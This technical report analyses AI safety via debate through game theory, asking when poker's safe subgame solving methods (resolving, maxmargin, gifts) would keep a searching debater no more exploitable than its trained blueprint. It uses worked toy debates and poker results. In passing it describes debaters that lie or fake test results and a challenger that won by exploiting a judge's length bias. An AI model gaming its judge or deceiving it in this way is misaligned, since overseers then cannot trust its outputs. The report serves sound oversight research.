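# What a safe subgame solving guarantee would require in oversight games

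## Debate as a game, and the terms needed to analyse it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot check by themselves. Two models argue about the answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model, and training rewards the model that the judge prefers. Irving et al. hoped that even a weak judge would end up rewarding true answers, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

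A trained debater can stop in the middle of a debate, spend more computation on the current position, and reply differently from how its training would have had it reply. In games with hidden information, this can hurt the debater, because a player that improves its reply to the opponent it expects may become easier for a different opponent to beat. Poker researchers met this problem in the 2010s and developed safe subgame solving, a family of methods that recompute a strategy during play and come with a proof that the new strategy is no easier to beat than the one prepared beforehand. Nobody appears to have published the full method for debate, so finding out when a debater could have the same guarantee requires checking each of the poker result's assumptions against debates as researchers actually run them.

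### The rules and the payoff

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not everything that bears on the choice. But if both debaters always make their strongest move, its outcome is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

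*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. A question *x* comes from a distribution μ over questions, and debater A answers yes or no. A and B then exchange messages, each a function of the question and the transcript so far. A verifier *V*, which stands for the judge, assigns the whole exchange a number between −1 and 1. A receives that number and B receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum. Each debater has a finite set of strategies, such as all language models of a given architecture and size.

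Current training runs come close to this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model plays both roles, writing a solution as proposer and criticising one as challenger. The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives *r* = 0.75 and the challenger receives 1 − *r* = 0.25. These payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but this does not change the equilibria, and 2*r* − 1 converts them to the scale from −1 to 1. The game is exactly constant-sum only while both debaters keep to the rules, because a debater that exceeds the word limit or breaks the required format receives a penalty that is not added to its opponent's payoff.

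*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a separate game for each question, in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues average over questions within a single game. The difference matters for worst-case claims because an average loss of 0.01 could mean losing 0.01 on every question or a full point on one question in a hundred.

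### Why equilibrium play matters

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium yields the same expected payoff, called the value of the game.

The argument for debate depends on the equilibria of the game. Its central claim, in the words of Irving and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also prove that in an idealised version, where the judge can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.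 Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads A to answer almost all questions correctly. Their theorem, for a protocol in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims, uses a variant of this criterion in which A commits to a strategy first and B then responds.

None of this applies to a debater that plays well but not optimally. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally, so *nearly* optimal play must be honest too. They hope it will be, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle, with both debaters learning honesty and then forgetting how to catch lies, so that lying starts to work again. It therefore matters how far a given debater is from equilibrium, which is usually measured by exploitability.

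### The terms, on a small example

In an invented debate, a proposer argues that a program works and reports that it passed two tests, a login test and a payment test. The proposer had time to run only one of them and made up the other result. The challenger may demand the log of one test before the judge decides.

If the challenger asks for the genuine log, the judge sides with the proposer and the challenger's payoff is −1. If the login result is the fake and the challenger asks for that log, the judge sees the fraud and the payoff is +1. Payment logs are harder to read, and the judge recognises a fake one only half the time, so asking for a faked payment log is worth 0 on average.

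A **strategy** gives a player a probability for each of its moves in every situation where it must move. The challenger's strategy here is a single number *p*, the probability of demanding the login log. A language model's strategy is the distribution over replies that its weights and prompt produce for each possible transcript.

An **information set** contains all the positions that a player cannot tell apart when it must move. The challenger reads the same report whichever result is fake, so both positions belong to one information set and the same *p* must apply to both. In chess, every information set holds a single position. Debates between current models have hidden information, as poker does. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, each debater first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought that neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

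A **best response** is the strategy that does best against one fixed opposing strategy. Suppose the challenger tosses a fair coin, *p* = 1/2. If the proposer fakes the login result, the challenger's expected payoff is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0. If the proposer fakes the payment result, it is ½ · (−1) + ½ · 0 = −1/2. The proposer's best response is therefore to fake the payment result every time.

In the **Nash equilibrium**, the challenger's *p* makes the two fakes equally good for the proposer. The challenger's payoff is 2*p* − 1 against a faked login result and −*p* against a faked payment result. Both payoffs equal −1/3 when *p* = 1/3. The proposer fakes the login result a third of the time.

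**Exploitability** compares what a strategy earns against a best response with what equilibrium play would earn. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it for player *i* as

exp(σᵢ) = uᵢ(σ\*) − uᵢ(σᵢ, BR(σᵢ))

where σᵢ is the player's strategy, σ\* is a Nash equilibrium, BR(σᵢ) is the opponent's best response to σᵢ, and uᵢ is the player's expected payoff. For the coin-tossing challenger this comes to −1/3 − (−1/2) = 1/6.

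A **blueprint** is the complete strategy that a player has before play begins. In poker it is usually an approximate solution of a simplified game, but Brown and Sandholm note that their techniques accept any strategy for the full game as the blueprint. A trained debater therefore counts as a blueprint, because it has a reply, good or bad, for every transcript. Subgame solving recomputes the strategy for the rest of the game, and it is **safe** if the result is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the blueprint is *p* = 1/2, a safe method could return any *p* from 1/4 to 1/2.

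Even with zero exploitability, the example is not a good debate. A challenger that plays its equilibrium strategy wins only one debate in three against a proposer that always lies. This low win rate comes from the rules, which allow only a single log, so better play by the challenger cannot fix it.

### Average and worst-case performance

Suppose now that the proposers the challenger met in training faked the login result 80% of the time. Three possible challengers compare as follows.

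| Challenger's strategy | Payoff against the familiar proposer | Payoff against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand the login log (*p* = 1) | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.67 |
| Toss a coin (*p* = 1/2) | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Equilibrium (*p* = 1/3) | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

The second column of payoffs reverses the order of the first. Anyone who picked a challenger by its results against the familiar proposer would pick the easiest one to beat.

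Debate experiments mostly report figures of the first kind. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. It defines judge accuracy as the share of debates the judge gets right when two copies of the same debater argue. Kenton and colleagues track how well the judge's verdicts match the truth and how often the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7% with debate training, compared with 72.6% without a challenger. These measures help show whether training works, but they describe play against an opponent from the same training run, and a different opponent can quickly change the results. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the challenger's critiques grew much longer, and it soon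 won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards length.

Poker provides the clearest evidence of how wide the gap between match results and exploitability can be. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In their matches against one another, the top three programs of 2016 were separated by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. Lisý and Bowling then built an opponent that reads a program's strategy, uses it to calculate the probability of each hidden hand, and looks one action ahead. This opponent is weaker than a true best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. All four competition programs they tested, including the second- and third-placed of 2016, were exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths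 per hand, whereas folding every hand loses 750. The least exploitable of the four had lost its match against one of the others.

### Search during play

Test-time search is computation a player does during the game, from the position it has reached, to find a better move than its prepared strategy offers. Debate research has used it from the start. In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used debaters that chose moves by search alone. Two players argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing each pixel. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate. Both players could see the image and every earlier move, so ordinary game-tree search, as used in Go programs, was enough.

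Poker was harder, and in 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) attribute the weakness of such programs to compression. The programs reduced a game of more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to about 10¹⁴, and so treated many different situations as one. But only one situation arises at a time, and a program can study that one in detail. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, had a blueprint that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones. It solved a finer version of the remaining game as each hand went on, and it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. The program DeepStack stored no complete strategy and instead recomputed before every action, in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

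Language models now do a looser version of this whenever they reason before answering. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) describes how this reasoning has grown from seconds in OpenAI's o1 to days or weeks in current set-ups. The extra reasoning comes with no proof about exploitability, and the poker experiments show why such a proof would be useful. In one simplified poker game, Brown and Sandholm cut a blueprint's exploitability from 345.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand to between 71 and 252, depending on the method of subgame solving. In another, the most intuitive method raised exploitability from 41 to 397. That method assumes the opponent has played as the blueprint predicts up to the current point. The safe methods drop this assumption by solving an enlarged version of the subgame, called a gadget game.

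The coin-tossing challenger can make the same mistake. It recalls that proposers fake the login result four times in five, works out the best reply, and moves from *p* = 1/2 to *p* = 1. This raises its payoff against the proposers it remembers from −0.10 to 0.60, but it also raises its exploitability from 1/6 to 2/3.

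## How a gadget game keeps subgame solving safe

The coin-tossing challenger became easier to beat because it searched for the best reply to the proposers it remembered. A gadget game prevents this by adding an opening move in which the opponent decides whether to enter the subgame, so the searching player has to prepare for every way the opponent might have arrived there. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a small game called Coin Toss, which works equally well as a debate. The payoffs and blueprints below are theirs. This report adds the debate story and the calculations that go beyond their published results, and those calculations are short enough to check by hand.

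### A debate about one flaw

A proposer makes a two-step argument. One step is flawed, each step is equally likely to be the flawed one, and only the proposer knows which it is. The proposer can either stop at a short answer, which ends the debate, or expand the argument. If the proposer expands it, the challenger either names the step it believes is flawed or concedes. The proposer receives these payoffs, and the challenger receives their negatives.

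| Where the flaw is | Proposer rests on the short answer | Expands, challenger names step 1 | Expands, challenger names step 2 | Expands, challenger concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Step 2 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

After an expansion, the challenger names step 1 with probability *a* and step 2 with probability *b*. Expanding is then worth 1 − 2*a* to a proposer whose flaw is in step 1, and 1 − 2*b* to one whose flaw is in step 2.

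A proposer that always rests averages 0, so no challenger can hold it below that. To hold it at exactly 0, the challenger must make expanding no better than resting in both cases. This requires 1 − 2*a* ≤ 0.5 and 1 − 2*b* ≤ −0.5, which means *a* ≥ 1/4 and *b* ≥ 3/4. The challenger can meet both conditions only by naming step 1 a quarter of the time and step 2 the rest of the time, so the value of the game is 0.

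This strategy depends on a branch of the debate that the challenger is no longer in. If we swapped the two payoffs for the short answer, the best strategy would be to name step 1 three quarters of the time, even though nothing after the expansion would change. A challenger that studied only the expanded argument could not find either strategy.

The challenger's blueprint names step 1 half the time, names step 2 a quarter of the time and concedes the remaining quarter. Conceding is an obvious mistake, since naming a step is never worse for the challenger, and including it helps show which methods remove such mistakes. Against this blueprint, expanding is worth 0 to the proposer if the flaw is in step 1 and 0.5 if it is in step 2. The proposer's best response is to rest in the first case and expand in the second, which gives 0.5 in both. The game's value is 0, so the blueprint's exploitability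 is 0.5.

For a challenger that never concedes, exploitability is the distance between *a* and 1/4. If *a* is above 1/4, for example, the proposer rests with a flaw in step 1 and expands with a flaw in step 2, which gives it ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (2*a* − 1) = *a* − 1/4.

### Searching with a fixed belief about the opponent

Suppose the challenger now stops after an expansion and searches. The obvious approach is to work out how likely each flaw is and reply accordingly. The proposer's blueprint expands three quarters of the time when the flaw is in step 1 and half the time when it is in step 2, so the chance that an expanded argument has its flaw in step 1 is

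(½ · ¾) / (½ · ¾ + ½ · ½) = 3/5.

Naming step 1 gives the proposer 3/5 · (−1) + 2/5 · 1 = −0.2, and naming step 2 gives it +0.2. The challenger therefore names step 1 every time. If the proposer follows its blueprint, the challenger's average over the whole debate rises from −0.0625 to +0.1875. But a proposer that learns of the change can rest whenever the flaw is in step 1 and expand whenever it is in step 2. It then gets 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 0.75 on average, which raises the challenger's exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75. Poker researchers call this approach unsafe subgame solving.

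The approach can fail even if the belief about the opponent is correct. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and hides the choice. In equilibrium, the first player picks each option a third of the time. Every reply then earns 0 on average, so "always rock" is a valid solution of the second player's subgame, but it loses every round to a first player who switches to paper. The flaw debate has the same weakness. In equilibrium, the proposer expands equally often with either flaw, if it expands at all. A challenger that knows this does equally well by naming either step, so its calculation doesn't identify the one safe mixture.

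### The resolving gadget, node by node

Burch and colleagues proposed the first repair, which they call re-solving and later papers call resolving. It works as follows in the flaw debate.

1. A chance node picks the location of the flaw. Its probabilities reflect only chance and the challenger's own earlier moves, which here makes them 1/2 and 1/2. The proposer's habit of expanding more often with a flaw in step 1 plays no part, because the proposer could have changed it.
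2. The proposer sees the location and makes a choice that the real debate does not contain. It can opt out and collect a fixed payoff, or enter the subgame.
3. The opt-out payoff is the proposer's counterfactual best-response value (CBV), which is what expanding would earn it against the challenger's blueprint. From the previous calculation this is 0 with a flaw in step 1 and 1/2 with a flaw in step 2.
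4. If the proposer enters, the challenger names a step or concedes without knowing the location, and the payoffs are those of the original debate.

The challenger solves this small game for an equilibrium, keeps its own strategy and discards the proposer's. In general, the chance node has one branch for each position at the top of the subgame. A constant factor makes the probabilities sum to one, and Burch and colleagues multiply the payoffs by the same factor to cancel it.

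The challenger now has a reason not to name step 1 every time: if it did, a proposer with a flaw in step 2 would turn down the 1/2 on offer and enter for 1. To keep both kinds of proposer from gaining by entering, the challenger needs 1 − 2*a* ≤ 0 and 1 − 2*b* ≤ 1/2, so *a* must be at least 1/2 and *b* at least 1/4.

### Proof that the result is no worse

The guarantee has two parts. The first concerns any change of strategy inside a subgame, whatever method produced it.

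**Theorem (Burch and colleagues).** Suppose the challenger changes its strategy only inside a subgame. Suppose also that, at every information set through which the proposer can enter the subgame, the proposer's CBV is no higher than it was against the blueprint. Then the challenger's exploitability in the whole game is no higher than the blueprint's.

The proof works backwards from the subgame to the start of the debate. Let *V*(*I*) be the proposer's CBV at information set *I* against the blueprint, and *V*′(*I*) its CBV against the new strategy. At the entrances to the subgame, *V*′ ≤ *V* by assumption. At information sets from which the debate can no longer reach the subgame, *V*′ = *V* because the challenger's strategy there is unchanged.

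Now take an earlier information set *I* where the proposer has to move. After a move *m*, chance and the challenger carry the debate to one of several later information sets *J*, or to an end with a fixed payoff, which the sum below treats as one more *J*. The move is worth

*V*(*I*, *m*) = Σ_J *q*(*J* | *I*, *m*) · *V*(*J*),

where *q* is the probability that chance and the challenger lead from *I* to *J* once the proposer has chosen *m*. The challenger has changed nothing outside the subgame, so *q* is the same for both strategies. If *V*′(*J*) ≤ *V*(*J*) for every *J*, then no move at *I* is worth more than before, and neither is the best move. Hence *V*′(*I*) ≤ *V*(*I*). Repeating the step leads back to the start of the debate, where the CBV is the proposer's ordinary best-response payoff. The value of the game has not moved, so exploitability has not risen.

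We still need to show that solving the gadget game produces such a strategy. Let *w*(*I*) be the probability that the gadget's chance node gives to entrance *I*. The proposer can guarantee itself Σ *w*(*I*) · *V*(*I*) by always opting out, and the challenger can prevent the proposer from getting more by playing its blueprint, so this sum is the value of the gadget game. If an equilibrium strategy for the challenger had *V*′(*I*) > *V*(*I*) at some entrance with *w*(*I*) > 0, the proposer could enter there, opt out everywhere else, and earn more than the value of the game, which is impossible against an equilibrium strategy.

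In the flaw debate, the gadget's value is ½ · 0 + ½ · ½ = 1/4. If the challenger always names step 1, the proposer can opt out when the flaw is in step 1 and enter when it is in step 2, which yields ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 1/2. This exceeds the gadget's value, so the unsafe strategy is not a solution of the gadget.

The argument also covers a challenger that searches in whichever subgame it reaches. Such a challenger in effect has a new strategy for every subgame before play begins, and the backward steps can start from all the subgames' entrances at once as long as the subgames do not overlap.

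Solvers usually stop before they reach an exact equilibrium, and Burch and colleagues bound how much this can raise exploitability. If the solution is exploitable by ε_R within the gadget, and the stored values used as opt-out payoffs fall short of the true best-response values by up to ε_S at each of *n* entrances, exploitability rises by at most (*n* − 1)ε_S + ε_R. If the opt-out payoffs are exact, it rises by at most ε_R, the solver's own error.

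The experiments used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started with an almost perfect equilibrium, deleted everything after the first round, and rebuilt it by search. As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling towards zero with resolving but levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand with unsafe solving. Another test started from a coarse strategy that was exploitable for 0.382 chips. Resolving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while it was 0.39 after 6,250 iterations of unsafe solving. Unsafe solving did earn about 0.004 chips per hand more than resolving when played against the coarse strategy. As in the flaw debate, unsafe solving did slightly better against a familiar opponent and much worse against a best response.

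### Margins

Resolving does not guarantee an improvement. The challenger's blueprint makes pointless concessions but still meets both conditions exactly (*a* = 1/2, *b* = 1/4), so a solver may return it unchanged. Brown and Sandholm point out that this suited the original purpose of saving memory. A program could store only the opponent's values at the top of each subgame and rebuild an equally good strategy when it needed one.

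Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, gave the search something to improve. They define a margin, which for each entrance is the proposer's old CBV minus its new one:

*M*(*I*) = *V*(*I*) − *V*′(*I*).

Resolving keeps every margin at zero or above, while maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In the flaw debate, the margins are 2*a* − 1 for a flaw in step 1 and 2*b* − 1/2 for a flaw in step 2. Raising *a* or *b* increases one margin without lowering the other, so maxmargin never concedes and *b* = 1 − *a*. The smaller margin is largest when both equal 1/4, at *a* = 5/8 and *b* = 3/8.

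A solver can find this strategy with a different gadget. The proposer first chooses an entrance, and each payoff in the subgame falls by that entrance's opt-out payoff. With a flaw in step 2, for example, the payoffs of +1 and −1 become +0.5 and −1.5. There is no longer a way to opt out. The proposer picks the entrance where the challenger has improved least, which forces the challenger to raise the smallest margin.

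Expanding now gets the proposer −1/4 when the flaw is in step 1 and +1/4 when it is in step 2. Its best response is still to rest in the first case and expand in the second, which averages ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.375. Moravcik and colleagues prove that if a best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls at least in proportion to the margin. Here the best response enters the subgame only when the flaw is in step 2, which has probability 1/2. The drop from 0.5 to 0.375 equals ½ · ¼.

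### Gifts

Maxmargin unnecessarily lowers the value of expanding with a flaw in step 1 from 0 to −1/4, although the proposer already prefers the short answer, which is worth 0.5. The challenger could let the value of expanding with that flaw rise to 0.5 without giving the proposer any reason to expand, and could then name step 2 more often.

A gift, in Brown and Sandholm's terms, is the amount an opponent gives up by reaching the subgame through a move that was not its best. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds the gift to the opt-out payoff. For a flaw in step 1, this raises the opt-out payoff from 0 to 0.5. For a flaw in step 2, expanding was already the best move, so there is no gift and the payoff stays at 0.5.

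With these payoffs, the resolving gadget requires only *a* ≥ 1/4 and *b* ≥ 1/4. Its solutions now include the optimal strategy, 1/4 and 3/4, but also the blueprint. Reach-maxmargin, which combines the new payoffs with maxmargin, gives 1/2 and 1/2, with an exploitability of 0.25. Brown and Sandholm introduce gifts by pointing to the optimal strategy (printing its two probabilities in reverse), but reach-maxmargin does not find that strategy in this game. It treats both entrances alike once the gift is in place, although only a flaw in step 2 gives the proposer a reason to enter.

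Brown and Sandholm count only gifts from moves that end the game at once, because the improvement promised by other gifts might not materialise. The 0.5 in the flaw debate is certain because the short answer ends the debate. If the short answer led to another exchange in which the challenger also searched, resting might be worth less than the blueprint suggests. The result would still be no worse than the blueprint.

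Using the same gift several times is a more serious error. Suppose that after every expansion a public coin toss decides which of two identical rounds of questioning follows, and that the blueprint names each step half the time in both. Its exploitability is 0.25. If the challenger searches in only one of the rounds, it can name step 2 every time there. A proposer with a flaw in step 1 then earns 1 in that round and 0 in the other, or 0.5 on average, which is no more than it gets by resting. Exploitability falls to 0. But a challenger that searches during play names step 2 every time in whichever round comes up. A proposer that expands with a flaw in step 1 then earns 1, and exploitability returns to 0.25. Brown and Sandholm divide the gift between the rounds to prevent this.

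### Results in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured all these methods on three simplified forms of Texas hold'em small enough to calculate best responses exactly. Their blueprints grouped similar hands. In the two Flop Hold'em games, for instance, each betting sequence has 1,286,792 information sets after the shared cards appear, and the blueprint sorted these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The search then used no grouping. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand for five of their nine tests.

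| Method | Small Flop, 30,000 groups | Large Flop, 200 groups | Large Flop, 2,000 groups | Large Flop, 30,000 groups | Turn, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.13 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 65.59 | 38.22 | 396.8 | 79.34 |
| Resolving | 5.41 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.11 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.34 | 134.7 | 77.89 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 4.15 | 134.0 | 72.22 | 18.80 | 233.5 |
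| Reach-maxmargin, gifts not divided | 2.59 | 130.3 | 66.79 | 16.41 | 175.5 |
| Resolving with estimated opt-out payoffs | 2.42 | 52.62 | 41.93 | 30.09 | 76.44 |

In eight of the nine tests, unsafe solving was less exploitable than every method with a proof. The almost tenfold rise mentioned earlier came from the ninth, Large Flop Hold'em with 30,000 groups, where resolving cut the same blueprint's exploitability to 23.11. Brown and Sandholm could identify the bad case because they could compute a best response in the full game. Anyone who cannot do that cannot tell whether they are in the bad case, so for them a proof is worth the weaker typical result.

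Gifts helped little when Brown and Sandholm divided them correctly among the subgames. The flop can come out in 1,755 ways, and the shares given to many of the resulting subgames had no effect. Giving every subgame the full gift worked better in these tests but weakens the guarantee. In one experiment, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 gave the lowest exploitability, while multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts. The method in the last row of the table, which uses estimates of the opponent's values in equilibrium play, also does well but lacks a no-worse guarantee.

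### Choosing among the gadget's solutions

A resolving gadget usually has many equilibria. In each, the proposer can do no better than opt out everywhere, and if it does, the challenger's replies after entry are never used. All replies that keep entry unprofitable then earn the same in the gadget, but their exploitability can differ. In the flaw debate, these replies are the strategies with *a* ≥ 1/2 and *b* ≥ 1/4. Their exploitability is 3/4 − *b*, ranging from 0.5 for the blueprint to 0.25 for naming each step half the time.

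Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, propose a rule for choosing among the gadget's equilibria. The rule requires the opponent to make each of the gadget's opening moves with at least some tiny probability, set in proportion to a prior, and then lets these probabilities shrink to zero. Because the opponent now occasionally enters the subgame, the challenger has to reply sensibly when it does, but entries are too rare to make the challenger give up safety. They call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium, and prove that for every ordinary equilibrium of the gadget, some gadget game sequential equilibrium leaves the opponent no better off at any entrance than the ordinary one does.

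They recommend the opponent's own blueprint as the prior. Unsafe solving uses the same information, but here it only breaks ties between strategies that are already safe. In the flaw debate, the prior gives weight 3/5 to a flaw in step 1 and 2/5 to a flaw in step 2. The safe strategy that does best against this mixture names step 1 three quarters of the time and step 2 otherwise. The following table compares it with the other methods.

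| Challenger's strategy after an expansion | Names step 1 | Names step 2 | Concedes | Challenger's payoff against the blueprint proposer | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.063 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| Resolving with the blueprint prior | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
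| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new rule removes the concessions and achieves three quarters of unsafe solving's gain against the familiar proposer, but it leaves the worst case unchanged. To improve the worst case, the prior would have to put more weight on a flaw in step 2, which is when a best-responding proposer actually expands.

In the experiments of Kubíček and colleagues, the prior usually did better than this. They tested it on Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel, with 25 blueprints taken from different stages of training and 20 random ones. Adding a prior never raised exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than half. Resolving with the blueprint prior gave results close to those of unsafe solving while keeping the guarantee, but the solver needed more iterations before the strategy settled. They have not yet tried the method on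 full Texas hold'em or combined it with gifts.

Their work also shows that maxmargin can do worse than resolving, contrary to a common view. Every maxmargin solution is also a solution of the resolving gadget, but maxmargin may exclude the best resolving solutions. In the flaw debate, for example, resolving allows 1/2 and 1/2, which has an exploitability of 0.25, while maxmargin allows only 5/8 and 3/8. In Leduc hold'em, resolving with a prior beat maxmargin. This may help explain why the makers of DeepStack found that resolving worked better in their early experiments.

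Choosing among the gadget game's solutions cannot help when its only solution is bad. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint is to always play rock. An opponent who picks scissors always loses to it, so the opt-out payoff for scissors is −1. The only strategy that keeps the payoff for scissors that low is to always play rock. The search therefore returns the blueprint, which loses every round to paper. A better strategy would have to do slightly worse against scissors to do much better against paper, but the no-worse condition rules this out because it applies to each entrance separately.

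In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues deliberately trade some safety for better results against a particular opponent. They maximise a weighted sum, with weight α on the average margin under a model of the opponent and 1 − α on the smallest margin. Their bound on exploitability grows with α, and it grows faster the further the modelled opponent is from equilibrium play. Beyond a certain α there is no bound. In the flaw debate, with the 3/5 and 2/5 belief as the model, the solution stays at maxmargin's 5/8 and 3/8 until α passes 5/6. It then switches to naming step 1 every time, and exploitability jumps from 0.375 to 0.75, which cannot happen when a prior only breaks ties.

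### The premises of the guarantee

The proof that resolving is no worse than the blueprint needs all of the following.

1. The game has two players and is zero-sum. The proof limits what the proposer can earn, and this limits the challenger's losses only if every point the challenger loses goes to the proposer.

2. Both players have perfect recall, which means that they never forget their own earlier moves or anything they have learned. The backward steps of the proof average over later information sets, with weights that do not depend on the proposer's own strategy. This breaks down if a proposer can forget how it reached one of them.

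3. The subgame is complete. It contains everything that can follow from its positions, together with every position that either player cannot tell apart from one already included. If the challenger left out the possibility of a flaw in step 2, the search would tell it to name step 1 every time.

4. The opt-out payoffs are exactly the opponent's CBVs against the blueprint. An opt-out payoff of 1 instead of 1/2 for a flaw in step 2, for example, would make the unsafe strategy look safe.

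5. The challenger has solved the gadget, with every reply that either debater could make included. An error in the solution can carry over in full to the whole debate, and the solver's own error figure does not cover replies missing from the search.

6. The payoffs in the gadget are the payoffs of the real debate. The calculations above charge the challenger a full point for naming the wrong step. If the judge sometimes accepts a wrong accusation, the challenger has solved a different game, and the theorem limits its exploitability only in that one.

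## When the rest of a transcript is a proper subgame

The guarantee for resolving requires a complete subgame, which contains every position that a player might confuse with the current one. In chess, that is only the position on the board, while in poker it is every combination of hidden cards. In a debate, the positions a debater might confuse depend on what the rules hide from that debater.

### Debates in which everything is public

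Suppose the debaters take turns, both read every message, and the judge's score depends only on the question and the transcript. The judge may still be unpredictable, but neither debater knows the votes in advance, so both can use the average score. Such a debate has perfect information, so each transcript is a single position and the subgame that starts there has a single root.

A challenger that solves this subgame exactly doesn't need a gadget. Nobody seems to have published a proof for debate, but one follows quickly from the theorem of Burch and colleagues. Let *v*(*h*) be the lowest payoff to which any challenger can hold a best-responding proposer after transcript *h*. The search computes *v*(*h*) by working backwards from the judge's scores, taking the proposer's lowest payoff wherever the challenger moves and its highest wherever the proposer moves. If the blueprint holds the proposer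 to *V*(*h*), then *V*(*h*) ≥ *v*(*h*) by definition. The search therefore does not raise the proposer's CBV at the only entrance, which is all the theorem requires.

With a single entrance, a challenger that searches exactly from its first move has an exploitability of zero, however bad its blueprint is, which is a stronger result than safety. The challenger avoids the trade-off it faced in the flaw debate, where doing better against one kind of proposer meant doing worse against the other.

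"Exactly" means that the search follows every possible continuation to the judge's verdict. No program could do this for messages dozens of words long. It would have to stop after a few messages and use a critic, a network that estimates the expected payoff from a position. If the critic's error is at most ε, the search may choose a reply that the critic overestimates by ε instead of one that it underestimates by ε. This can reduce the expected payoff by up to 2ε per move, or 2ε*m* over *m* moves. With ε = 0.05 and three replies, the challenger could lose 0.3.

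Perfect information makes the gadget unnecessary, but an approximate search can still be unsafe because it may make mistakes that the blueprint didn't. Suppose one objection is worth 0.20 to the challenger and another is worth 0.10, and the blueprint raises the first. If the critic estimates their values at 0.15 and 0.25, the search switches to the second, and exploitability can rise by 0.10.

Hidden information adds a further problem, because a position's value then depends on what the players would do in other positions that look the same to them. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, built a program for dark chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. The program uses estimates based on the chess engine Stockfish where its search stops, and they acknowledge that this approach has no theoretical justification.

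### Private reasoning

The private chains of thought in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues are formally hidden information. The challenger cannot tell apart two positions that differ only in the proposer's private chain of thought, so its information set contains one position for every chain of thought the proposer might have written.

But these positions are equivalent if the notes affect neither the judge's score nor the messages a debater can send later. Zhang and Sandholm call such positions transpositions, after the chess term for reaching the same position by different moves. The proposer can earn the same from each, so its CBV is the same at every entrance. An exact search that keeps one of these values from rising therefore keeps them all from rising.

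Private notes also don't give the proposer any new way to win. Suppose its notes lead it to concede a point in 30% of the debates that reach a certain transcript. A proposer without notes could concede with probability 0.3 at that transcript, and the judge would see each transcript just as often.

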